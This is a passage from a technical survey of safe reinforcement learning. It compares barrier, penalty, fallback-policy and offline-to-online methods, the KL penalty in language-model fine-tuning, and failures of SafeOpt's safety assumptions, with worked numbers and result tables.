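The same task also shows the barrier's main weakness, which is that it needs a feasible starting policy. In another experiment the limit was 0.1 bombs, so an untrained policy that hits 0.8 is far over it. The margin is then negative, and its logarithm is undefined. The published steps of IPO include no separate procedure for bringing such a policy within the limit.

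### Staying inside the barrier

A barrier doesn't guarantee safety, even from a feasible start. A large training step can jump over the region where the penalty is high. The algorithm also has to estimate the margin from a limited number of episodes, and when the margin is nearly zero, a small error greatly changes the barrier's force, because that force depends on dividing by the margin.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove that a barrier method with suitably small steps avoids both problems. With high probability, every policy during training satisfies the constraints, and the final one is close to the best, apart from an error due to the network's limits. The proof assumes that small changes to the network's weights have a limited effect on its choice of actions, and that the type of policy meets some technical conditions.

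The guarantee requires much more data. The number of samples needed to get within ε of the best reward grows as 1/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about 1/ε⁴ for a leading method that only keeps the average violation over training at zero. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by about 64 instead of 16.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the idea to training on human judgments, a common way to fine-tune language models. The policy has to become more helpful while staying above a threshold for harmlessness, but the algorithm receives only yes-or-no answers from human raters, with no numerical score for either quality. To work out how to update the policy, it makes small random changes to it, and raters compare the resulting responses with the original ones. Because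 people read these responses, Chen and colleagues require the altered policies to meet the harmlessness threshold too.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of the safety margin, so the barrier is stronger when data are scarce. It generates each pair of responses from the same random seed, which removes much of the chance variation between them. It also limits each step according to how fast the margin might be shrinking. The algorithm still needs a starting policy known to meet every threshold by some margin, and they suggest using a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

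With these conditions, they prove that every policy the algorithm runs is feasible with high probability. The guarantee covers the average over responses, so single responses can still be harmful. The method also appears to need a very large number of human answers for large models. For a policy with n parameters, the bound on that number grows as 1/ε⁸ + n⁵/ε⁷. Chen and colleagues note that the leading term doesn't depend on n, but ignoring constants, it exceeds the second term only if ε is below 1/n⁵. For a policy with 1,000 parameters, that means an error below 10⁻¹⁵. In their experiments, on an artificial problem and a language-model task, the method kept a positive margin throughout training. The comparison method, which used a moving penalty weight, repeatedly crossed the limit but ended closer to the best reward.

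### Barriers that move or bend

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to keep a barrier's early warning while removing its fixed loss of reward or its need for a feasible start.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) presents C3PO, an algorithm whose barrier moves closer to the cost limit as the policy does. C3PO penalises an update if it would increase the cost by more than a set fraction of the remaining margin, which was 5% in the experiments. With a budget of 25 and a current cost of 5, an update can add 1 unit of cost without a penalty. The margin is then 19, so the next update can add 0.95. A policy that uses its full allowance every time halves its margin about every 14 updates and can get arbitrarily close to the limit. The relaxation therefore depends on the policy's current cost and needs no timetable. If the cost is already over budget,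 C3PO switches to an ordinary penalty on the excess.

Milosevic and colleagues dispute the common view that safety during training reduces final reward. They argue that a policy that reaches the cost limit too early can get stuck there with a mediocre solution, while one that approaches it gradually from the safe side has more chance of finding a good one. In their tests, C3PO earned more reward overall than earlier PPO-based penalty methods, generally at lower cost. The direct evidence for their argument is weaker, because it comes from training curves they describe as hand-picked. C3PO also finished over the budget of 25 on two of the eight tasks, with costs of 53.4 on CarButton and 37.9 on PointGoal. On Humanoid it used 1.2 of its 25 units and earned about 6% less reward than C-TRPO, a slower method by the same group that used 12.2.

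Another solution is to change the barrier so that it never becomes infinite. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm until the policy is very close to the limit, then continues it as a straight line past the limit. This lets training start from an unsafe policy. The paper's algorithm, PCPO, also gives the policy a small extra reward for exploring close to the boundary. The paper compares PCPO with IPO on four simulated robots that had to run under a speed limit, using six random seeds.

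| Robot | Cost limit | IPO cost | PCPO cost | IPO reward | PCPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 247 | 239 | 1,096 | 1,342 |
| Walker | 333 | 344 | 313 | 3,138 | 3,572 |
| Ant | 465 | 505 | 449 | 3,966 | 3,752 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 476 | 432 | 3,835 | 3,747 |

IPO exceeded the limit on three of the four robots, which a true barrier would have prevented. This supports the point that the logarithm alone doesn't keep a neural network inside the feasible region. PCPO finished under the limit on all four robots and got a higher reward than IPO on two.

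Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also found that IPO failed to produce a compliant policy on navigation tasks. Their algorithm, IP3O, gives a policy an incentive to stay below the cost limit, but the incentive levels off as the margin grows, so the policy gains little from extreme caution. Past the limit, the incentive becomes a penalty. The setting α controls how far inside the limit the incentive extends. In their tests on two running robots, an α of 0.5 kept costs under the limit with reasonable reward, while 0.1 led to higher reward but frequent violations. They chose a different α for each of their three sets of benchmark tasks and kept it constant during training.

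*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal result for training that starts from an unsafe policy. Its method penalises violations and limits how much the policy can change in one update. If the penalty is large enough, the total violation never increases from one update to the next, whatever the initial policy, and once a policy satisfies the constraints, it continues to do so. This theorem applies to an idealised algorithm whose steps may be too small to be useful. The practical version allows larger steps but only bounds the worst violation.

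### Caution that depends on what the model knows

A policy can be close to danger without anyone realising, because the system has little experience of the situation it is entering. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method known as CAP. The algorithm learns a model that predicts the results of actions, then uses it to plan. An inaccurate model can make a dangerous plan look safe, so CAP inflates the cost of each action:

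cost used for planning = predicted cost + κ × uncertainty

In a small environment, the uncertainty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the system has tried a given action in a given state. If the predicted cost is 0.1 and κ is 2, the planner treats the cost as 1.1 after 4 tries and 0.3 after 100. The constraint therefore loosens as data accumulate, even if κ stays the same. In larger environments, CAP trains several neural networks to make the same predictions and estimates the uncertainty from their outputs.

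The weight κ changes as well. After each episode, the algorithm compares the real cost with the limit:

new κ = max(0, κ + α × (observed cost − limit))

Here α is a small step size. The rule has the same form as the update for λ, but λ multiplies the cost itself, while κ multiplies the uncertainty. Even a large κ has little effect on actions the system has tried many times, because their uncertainty is small.

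Ma and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a sufficiently large penalty keeps every policy feasible during training with high probability. The penalty in the proof is so large that the planner may find no acceptable plan. For a grid of 64 squares with four actions, 30 rounds of training and a 5% chance of failure, the penalty formula gives about 1.03 for an action the system has tried 100 times, before it is multiplied by a further constant. The highest real cost of a step in their grid experiments was 1. They therefore replaced the formula with the adjustable κ, which works better but lacks the guarantee.

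On 100 randomly generated grids, CAP had no violations during training and came very close to the best possible reward. Versions with a small fixed κ had more violations and earned less reward, apparently because a value that suited one grid was too lax or too strict for another. With κ fixed at 0, the algorithm eventually found the best policy but had the most violations during training.

Ma and colleagues then tested CAP on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, and on a racing game in which the car had to avoid skidding and the policy's only input was images. On the robot, CAP exceeded the limit in an average of 1.7 of its 100 training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts λ during training, needed ten times as many episodes to earn a similar reward and exceeded the limit in 108 of them. After 100 episodes, PPO-Lagrangian had no violations because it hadn't yet learned to run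 fast enough to break the limit.

Some of CAP's advantage comes from learning a model, which reduces the real experience it needs. To isolate the effect of the penalty, the researchers ran the same algorithm with κ fixed at 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. In both environments, 0 and 0.1 led to high costs and many violations, while 10 stopped the policy from learning to earn reward. The adaptive version had far fewer violations during training than the fixed versions that learned the task, and balanced reward and cost better than any of them. Finding a suitable fixed value would have taken trial and error, and the trials would have caused violations.

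CAP was much less safe in the racing game, where it violated the limit in about 93 of 200 episodes. The limit was zero, so a single skid counted as a violation, and the car could hardly learn what causes skidding without skidding. CAP also collects its first data with a random policy. Random movements were too slow to break the limit on the running robot, but random driving had an average cost of 159.

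### A teacher that steps in

Budgets and penalties influence what a policy learns, but they don't interrupt a dangerous action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta et al., 2020) adds a second program that stops the policy when it is acting dangerously. Sootla and colleagues describe this program as a teacher and the policy in training as its student.

The teacher has a set of possible interventions, each with a trigger zone and a rule for where to put the student when it enters that zone. The zone must include all dangerous states and can include a buffer around them. For a robot learning to move around a building, the danger might be a stairwell, and the trigger zone everything within 2 metres of it. If the robot enters the zone, the teacher moves it back to a safe place, and it earns no reward for its time in the zone. As the robot improves, the teacher might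 switch to an intervention with a half-metre zone, which lets the robot practise closer to the stairs.

A student could learn to rely on these rescues and become dangerous once the teacher is gone. The method therefore limits the student's average time in dangerous states and its average time in the trigger zone. If the two limits add up to no more than the original safety limit, any policy that meets both is safe without the teacher. For example, if the original limit is 0.10 dangerous steps per episode, the teacher could allow 0.02 dangerous steps and 0.08 steps in the trigger zone.

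The teacher learns the order of interventions, which is the relaxation schedule, through its own reinforcement learning. It can't observe the student's policy directly, so it relies on statistics from tests of the student's performance. After each stage it chooses the next intervention, and its reward is the improvement in the student's performance. These improvements add up to the student's final performance, so the teacher has no incentive to be more cautious than the student's progress requires. Safety comes from the trigger zones, which people have to design in advance. They need to know which situations are dangerous and have a reliable way to move the student out of them.

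The teacher has to train a student from start to finish to evaluate one sequence of interventions, so it must learn from several students before it can help a new one. Sootla and colleagues consider this worthwhile when a teacher can transfer what it learned on one task to another. For a new and poorly understood task, they prefer Simmer, which adjusts its budget during a single training run. They also suggest combining the two methods, since Simmer cannot rescue a policy that has already exceeded its budget.

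## What if the caution is built into the starting policy?

Most of the methods in the previous section start with an untrained policy, which is a large part of why they produce an early burst of violations. Designers can avoid some of these violations by first training the policy on recorded data, such as logs from an older controller, or in a simulator, and making the training pessimistic about anything the data or simulator doesn't cover well. The policy is then already cautious when it starts acting in the real environment, and it improves from there. When the early training uses recorded data, researchers call the sequence offline-to-online reinforcement learning.

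Caution that comes from pessimistic training is spread through a network's weights, so it is harder to relax in a controlled way than a budget or a penalty weight, which is a number that someone can change. The caution can vanish as soon as online learning begins, or persist long after it has stopped being useful.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Many of these algorithms learn a Q-value for each action in each situation, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Recorded data contain only some of the possible actions, so the network has to estimate the others without data. A policy that picks the highest Q-value will therefore tend to pick the action whose value is most overestimated. An offline system can't correct this mistake by trying the action and observing the reward, as an online system would.

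Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline method from 2020, deals with this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

The term lowers the estimates for actions the policy is likely to choose and raises them for actions in the data. If the policy sticks to recorded actions, the two averages cancel out. If it favors an unfamiliar action, training lowers that action's estimate until the policy no longer favors it. The number α sets the strength of the pessimism.

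This works well offline, but can cause trouble once the system starts collecting its own data. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that CQL's estimates ended up far below the rewards its policy actually earned. Suppose a delivery robot's usual route is worth 50 points, but pessimistic training has left its estimate at 10. The robot tries a detour worth 30. As its estimate for the detour rises towards 30, the detour looks better than the usual route, and training shifts the policy towards it. Performance falls, and the robot has to spend time correcting its estimates before it can improve on its starting policy. In the paper's experiments, performance recovered while the Q-values were adjusting to the right scale.

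*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a second mechanism, called a downward spiral. An action's Q-value depends partly on the Q-values of the actions that follow it. When the robot enters a slightly unfamiliar situation, the next actions have very low estimates, which pull down the estimate for the action that led there. On a simulated kitchen task, CQL's success rate dropped almost to zero when online learning began without the old data, and it never recovered.

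Other offline methods avoid the drop but improve slowly. *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) gives the example of TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. It can move to online learning without a drop, but it settles on a worse policy.

### Keeping the policy without keeping the pessimism

Cal-QL changes CQL so that the estimates are still low, but not unrealistically low. It stops pushing a Q-value down once it falls below a reference value, usually the reward that the recorded behaviour earned from the same situation. If the reference in the robot example is 35, the usual route keeps an estimate of about 35 or more, and a detour worth 30 no longer looks attractive. A detour worth 40 could still look attractive, so the protection depends on the reference value.

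Nakamoto and colleagues compared Cal-QL and CQL on 11 simulated tasks, scored out of 100. Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 before online learning to 90 afterwards, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. Average regret, on a scale where 1 is the worst, was 0.22 for Cal-QL and 0.41 for CQL. The methods differed most on a task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, where CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. In a separate maze experiment, Cal-QL helped when the recorded data covered a narrow range of behaviour. With diverse data, CQL's estimates were already on about the right scale, and the two methods did equally well.

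Cal-QL normally keeps training on the old data alongside the new. When Zhou and colleagues removed the old data, its performance also dropped at first, then recovered but struggled to exceed its starting level. Their remedy, WSRL, runs the pretrained policy unchanged for the first 5,000 steps, then trains on that experience with an ordinary online algorithm that has no pessimism. They report that WSRL learned faster and reached better final performance than earlier methods, including ones that kept the old data.

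Later work has made the warm-up look less dependable. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) varied its length, but no setting reliably prevented an early collapse across their tasks. They also tried keeping the Q-values close to their pretrained versions, which slowed the change in the Q-values but didn't stop performance from collapsing. This suggests that stabilising the Q-values isn't enough if the policy can change quickly.

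More data may not help either. De Lara and Shkurti generated larger and larger datasets from a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when there was enough data to learn an optimal policy offline, online training quickly undid that policy. They suggest that the pretrained network and the best online network are like two hills with a valley between them, so training has to pass through bad policies to get from one to the other. When they blended the weights of the two networks in different proportions, the intermediate policies did poorly on the tasks where performance had dropped. This evidence is only suggestive, because real training needn't follow a straight line between the networks. Their method, SMAC, shapes the Q-values offline to resemble those that online training would produce. It moved from offline to online training without a drop in performance on any of the six test tasks,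 and it reduced regret by 34% to 58% on four of them, relative to the best alternative.

*OGPO* (2026) changes the policy only when several value networks agree on whether an action is better or worse than average. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the pretrained policy but discards the pessimistic Q-values. It then briefly trains a new value network on the old data before online learning starts.

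Whether to protect the starting policy depends on how good it is. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 63 combinations of task, data and pretraining method. The pretrained policy was clearly better than the behaviour in the data in 32 of them, and methods that preserved the policy did better in 24 of those. The data were better than the policy in 23 combinations, and methods that reused the data did better in 19 of those. So if a very cautious policy performs worse than the data it was trained on, preserving it is a poor choice, at least for reward.

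### When there is also a safety budget

Almost all of these experiments measure task success, which can drop without any rise in danger. A policy can also avoid the drop and still exceed a safety budget. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies the version of the problem with a safety budget, using an algorithm that learns separate Q-values for reward and cost.

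They found that a cautious starting policy often had what they call inertia. Its cost stayed far below the limit for a long time after online learning began, and its reward hardly improved. Most recorded actions were safe, so the network assigned a very low cost to familiar actions, while pessimistic training led it to assign a high cost to unfamiliar ones. Together, these estimates discouraged the policy from changing.

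The penalty weight λ is also a problem because a value that suits offline training may be useless online. On one task, the offline algorithm ended with λ at about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. Starting online training at 1,500 would make the policy give up almost any reward to avoid a little cost, but starting at zero led to large violations before λ rose enough.

The Marvel method first re-estimates the starting policy's reward and cost from the same recorded data, but without the pessimism. This step doesn't change the policy. Marvel then fine-tunes the policy online, using a controller that raises λ quickly when costs are over the limit and adjusts it more gently near the limit. The table gives reward and cost, in that order, at the end of training. The cost limit was 20.

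| Task | Starting policy | Plain fine-tuning | Marvel | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 177 / 18.5 | 604 / 19.8 | 242 / 10.9 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3 | 132 / 23.0 | 307 / 5.5 | 315 / 5.6 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 142 / 24.1 | 341 / 19.5 | 115 / 12.7 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 391 / 16.9 | 548 / 18.2 | 294 / 7.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
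| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17 | 974 / 15.4 | 1,545 / 20.0 | 1,074 / 28.8 |

Plain fine-tuning ended with less reward than training a new policy on four of the six tasks, so the cautious start was often worse than starting from scratch. Marvel did much better on most of them. On CarRun and AntCircle, however, the starting policy was well over the limit, so training a policy to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions doesn't guarantee that it will be safe.

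Marvel doesn't ensure safety throughout training, either. Its re-estimated values were too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because it encourages exploration, but they acknowledge that costs can spike when online learning begins. Their results also count against starting over with a fresh value network, which ended with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51 on BallCircle.

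### Keeping the cautious policy as a fallback

If fine-tuning can destroy the caution in a policy, one solution is to keep an untouched copy that takes over when necessary. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this with a recovery policy trained for the purpose. A second network predicts whether the main policy's next few actions will lead to a failure that a person would have to fix, such as a broken object. If the predicted risk is too high, the recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy and the predictor both stay frozen while the main policy learns.

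On a real robot arm, the method reduced failures during training by 73.1% compared with the same fine-tuning algorithm without protection. In simulation the average reduction was 43.6%, which still left about 880 to 3,400 failed episodes per task over a million steps. The predictor also has to learn from examples of failure. People guided the real arm by remote control for 30 to 60 minutes per task to provide demonstrations, including deliberate failures. Causing failures on purpose is reasonable for a robot pushing a block, but much less so when a single failure would be a disaster.

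SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues' algorithm from an earlier section, offers a stronger guarantee. It hands control to the baseline policy when the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of further cost would reach the budget. Like CAP, it makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 25, the robot has incurred a cost of 10, and the predicted further cost is 8. With an uncertainty penalty of 9, the total is 27, so the baseline policy takes over. After more data reduce the penalty to 3, the total is 21, and the new policy can act in the same situation.

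The new policy learns inside the model, where mistakes are harmless. Whenever it would trigger the fallback, the simulated episode ends and the policy receives a low estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from that point. This teaches it to avoid the fallback if it can do better safely. When the researchers removed this feature, the policy got no signal that it was triggering the baseline and continued to do badly on the safety measure in two tasks. SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain situations. Without enough of this bonus, the policy could stay in a small safe area and never gather the data needed to show that a larger one is safe.

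Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER is safe and that, with high probability, its total regret over N episodes grows in proportion to √N, apart from a factor that depends on how hard the environment is to learn. Ignoring that factor, four times as many episodes only double the total regret, so the average loss per episode halves, and the cautious start lowers average performance less as learning goes on.

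The assumption requires the baseline to meet the budget in every plausible environment and, from every situation, to have an expected further cost no higher than that of the best safe policy. The second condition is needed because the new policy may reach situations the baseline would never enter, and the baseline must still be able to recover safely from them, so a policy that is safe only because it avoids situations it couldn't handle wouldn't qualify.

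In the main experiments, the researchers trained baselines in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment. To make the baselines cautious, they varied the physics during training and added a cost wherever the variations produced different next states. On all five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. The costs compared with the limit were averages over batches of 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded it.

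They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout learning and finished with about twice the baseline's reward. In another test, which used a baseline trained on only about ten minutes of recorded driving, the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

The baseline helped the robot learn as well as handle emergencies. In one comparison, a simple program that braked the robot kept it safe, but learning was slower than with a baseline that could move around. Policies that learned from scratch, with either kind of fallback, failed to master the task within 200 episodes. In another test, three baselines with different degrees of caution all led to near-optimal final policies, which suggests that a designer who is unsure how cautious to make the baseline can err on the side of caution.

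### Learning from a guide and then leaving it

SOOPER always keeps its fallback, though it uses it less and less. *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents a safe guide method, SaGui, in which the new policy eventually stops relying on its guide. The guide trains in a simulator or laboratory, where violations are acceptable, without information about the real task. It receives the safety costs and a reward for moving to states far from its current one, so it learns to explore widely while avoiding danger. One guide can then help with many tasks.

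When the real task arrives, the guide collects the first data and a new policy, the student, starts to learn. At each step the student receives:

task reward + λ × log(probability that the guide would take the same action)

Here λ is the usual penalty weight, which rises and falls with the student's own costs. Suppose the guide takes one action 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 3.9, so when λ is 2, the student needs 7.8 extra points of task reward to prefer the unlikely action. When λ has fallen to 0.1, it needs only 0.39. The student therefore imitates the guide while its own behavior is unsafe and gains independence as it becomes safe, without a preset schedule. Yang and colleagues report that this almost completely prevented violations on the real task, and that students learned faster than they did with a guide that hadn't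 learned to explore widely.

The method depends on the simulator capturing everything that affects safety. If the real environment contains a hazard that the guide never encountered, imitating the guide offers no protection against that hazard.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* describes a related algorithm, SPACE, which keeps the policy within a certain distance of a baseline. The distance starts small and grows when the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the last update. Giving a policy more freedom after its cost has risen is the opposite of what Simmer does with its budget. But staying close to a baseline is cautious only if the baseline is safe for the new task, and SPACE allows for one that is unsafe, in which case there may be no safe policy nearby. Each update ends by moving the policy back towards the safety limit, and the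 extra distance gives it room to get there. In tests, SPACE had about a tenth as many violations as leading methods and around 40% more reward.

### The KL penalty in language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model in a similar way. They start with a reference model that already behaves acceptably, reward the answers that people or an automatic grader prefer, and penalise the model for moving away from the reference:

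maximise average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The KL divergence measures how different the two models' answers are. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference, averaged over the new model's answers. It is zero if the models are identical. The number β is a caution setting, and lowering it relaxes the constraint.

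If training reaches the best possible policy for a given β, the probability of each answer is proportional to:

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Cho and colleagues give the same formula for robots. The exponential makes β hard to adjust safely. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1% of the time, and B earns 1 more point of reward. At β = 1, B's weight is 1 × e, or about 2.7, against 99 for A, so B's probability is about 2.7%. At β = 0.2, B's weight is e⁵, or about 148, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. The table shows what happens as β falls in steps of 0.2, with a last step to 0.1.

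| β | Probability of answer B |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7% |
| 0.8 | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 5.1% |
| 0.4 | 11.0% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The first three steps together add about 8 percentage points, and the fourth adds 49. If B is a harmful answer that the grader wrongly prefers, someone who checked the model at each step would see a slow, manageable rise until the model suddenly began to give B most of the time. The change is smoother if 1/β rises in equal steps, with β going from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. B's probability then rises from 2.7% to 7%, 17%, 36% and 60%. Real training may lag behind these figures because it takes time to reach the best policy for each β.

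The penalty can also be as large for a harmless change of style as for a dangerous change of content, because it treats all departures from the reference model alike. It doesn't penalize any bad habits the model keeps from the reference, so staying close to the starting point is safe only to the extent that the starting point was safe.

The clearest recent test of lowering the penalty comes from robot control. Cho and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, adds a KL penalty to online fine-tuning and reduces its weight, β, linearly to zero. It also keeps a small amount of CQL's pessimism throughout. On six simulated tasks, ANCHOR greatly reduced the early collapse and had the highest average success rate at the end. Reducing β gradually worked better than keeping it fixed or leaving out the penalty from the start. The experiments measured success rates, so they don't show how the schedule would affect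 safety.

Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on total regret that shows when to let go. It has three parts:

(steps under the penalty × shortfall of the starting policy) + cost of the limited changes made meanwhile + regret after release

If the starting policy earns 2 points less per step than the best one, 1,000 steps under the penalty contribute up to 2,000 points of regret. If it earns 0.1 less, they contribute at most 100. A better starting policy therefore justifies keeping the penalty longer. The researchers present this as an interpretation of why the method works, not a guarantee that it will.

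A developer can also relax the penalty without changing β, by resetting the reference. After each round of training, the current model becomes the reference for the next round. In the example, with β fixed at 1, the first round takes B from 1% to 2.7%. Each further round multiplies the odds of B by e, giving 7%, 17%, 36% and then 60% after five rounds, the same as a single round at β = 0.2. After ten rounds B has reached 99.6%. Every round looks equally cautious because the model stays close to the previous one, and the developer would see how far it has moved only by comparing it with the original model.

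## When does moving outward from a safe start fail?

SafeOpt's proof of safety depends on assumptions about the machine. If one of them is wrong, the algorithm can leave the safe region while its bounds still show a comfortable margin. Even if all the assumptions are correct, the algorithm can get stuck in a poor part of the safe region with no safe route to a better one.

### How often the usual shortcut fails

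SafeOpt's safety theorem prescribes a multiplier for the model's standard deviation, but engineers usually use a constant instead. Berkenkamp and colleagues, for example, used 2 on their drone. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of takes a shortcut of this kind, which invalidates the guarantee.

To find out how much this matters, they generated 100 artificial functions, so they could compare the model's bounds with the true values. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process to each set, with a multiplier of 2. On average, the true function went outside the bounds at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 fits per function.

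A bound can be wrong in a place the algorithm never visits, so they also ran SafeOpt. They gave it a valid limit on the function's slope and set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, which left some settings safe and others unsafe. They ran it 10,000 times on one function, from random safe starting points. With a multiplier of 2, SafeOpt violated the safety threshold in 2,862 runs. With the theoretical formula and the correct figure for the function's roughness, it never did. When they gave the formula a quarter of the true roughness figure, SafeOpt violated the threshold in 1,338 runs.

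That function produced the worst results of the 100. The violation rate across all of them averaged 3.95% with the multiplier of 2 and 0.86% with the wrong roughness figure. These averages better describe a typical case, but someone tuning a real machine has only one function and can't tell beforehand whether it is one of the bad ones.

### What the user would have to know

The roughness figure, B in the formula for the multiplier, is an upper limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that goes with the chosen Gaussian process. The norm is larger for functions with larger, more abrupt changes.

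Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use a standard result that makes the connection exact. The model gives every pair of settings a similarity, k, which is typically 1 for identical settings and close to 0 for very different ones. If the function's value differs by Δ between two settings, its norm must be at least:

Δ / √(2(1 − k))

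A change of 2 between settings with a similarity of 0.5 requires a norm of at least 2. The same change between settings with a similarity of 0.98 requires a norm of at least 10. A single sharp drop anywhere in the range therefore makes the norm large, even if the drop is at a setting nobody has tried.

This is why users can hardly know the norm in advance. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) reviews the known ways of calculating it. Some need the exact values of the function, which the user is trying to learn. Others give only lower bounds in practice, while safety requires an upper bound. Users also can't find a suitable figure by trial and error, because the trials would already have to be safe. The paper concludes that nobody can currently derive a reliable bound from ordinary engineering knowledge.

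Guessing high creates a different problem, because the formula adds B directly to the multiplier. A guess of 20 makes the margin of error more than ten times as wide as a multiplier of 2 does. The table shows the results for the 100 functions, all with a true norm of 10. Final performance is scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
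|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| Norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With B, the assumed norm, set to twice the true value, more than two-thirds of runs never began exploring because the bounds were too wide to certify anything new. Even with the correct value, 30% of runs never began exploring. The unsafe settings also gave the best final performance, so someone tuning B for better results would tend to move it toward unsafe values.

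### Relying on a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues' solution is to remove the norm from the safety rule. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), relies on the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest possible slope, and on E, the largest possible measurement error. If a test at x gives a reading y, and the safety threshold is h, LoSBO certifies another setting x′ when:

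y − E − L × |x′ − x| ≥ h

The proof is SafeOpt's induction with y − E in place of the model's lower bound. A reading y can exceed the true safety value at x by at most E, so y − E is never higher than that value. In the earlier speed example, where L is 2 and the threshold is 0, a reading of 1.0 shows that another 0.5 m/s is safe if measurements are perfect, but only 0.45 m/s if they can be wrong by 0.1.

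This guarantee holds with certainty, while SafeOpt's holds only with high probability. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose the next test from the certified settings, but a bad model can only slow the search. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, higher than any version of SafeOpt in the table.

In the comparison, LoSBO had information that a real user might lack. The researchers calculated L from the function itself and added 10%, and they knew a hard limit on the measurement noise in their main tests. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest that engineers could derive L from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Still, L describes something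 an engineer can check, such as the most clearance a robot could lose for each extra metre per second.

LoSBO also can't reduce E by repeating a test, whereas a Gaussian process becomes more certain as repeated tests average out the noise. Fiedler and colleagues haven't proved that LoSBO eventually explores everything within its reach. They suspect it wouldn't in some unusual cases, although they saw none in their experiments.

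### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach keeps the norm but estimates it during the search. The norm of the Gaussian process's prediction is easy to calculate, but it tends to be too low because the prediction is smooth wherever data are missing. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) therefore generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far. Their norms are known, and the algorithm uses the average plus a statistical margin as its limit. This works only if the random functions are, on average, at least as rough as the real one.

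The 2025 method by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues uses a value near the top of the range instead of the average. It generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm, sets aside a limited number of the largest and uses the next largest norm as the limit. As measurements accumulate, the random functions can differ less from the real one, and the limit tightens. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the limit was too low for only two, although the settings allowed a failure rate of 10%.

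The researchers also compared their method with SafeOpt on a function with a true norm of 5. SafeOpt tested unsafe settings when they set its assumed norm to 1, and failed to find the best setting in time when they set it to 25. The new method stayed safe and found the best setting. On a real pendulum, it improved a balancing controller over 30 tests without a safety violation.

The guarantee assumes that the real function's norm is like another draw from the process that generated the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prior belief about nature. The test on 200 functions can't establish whether the belief is right, because those functions were also artificial.

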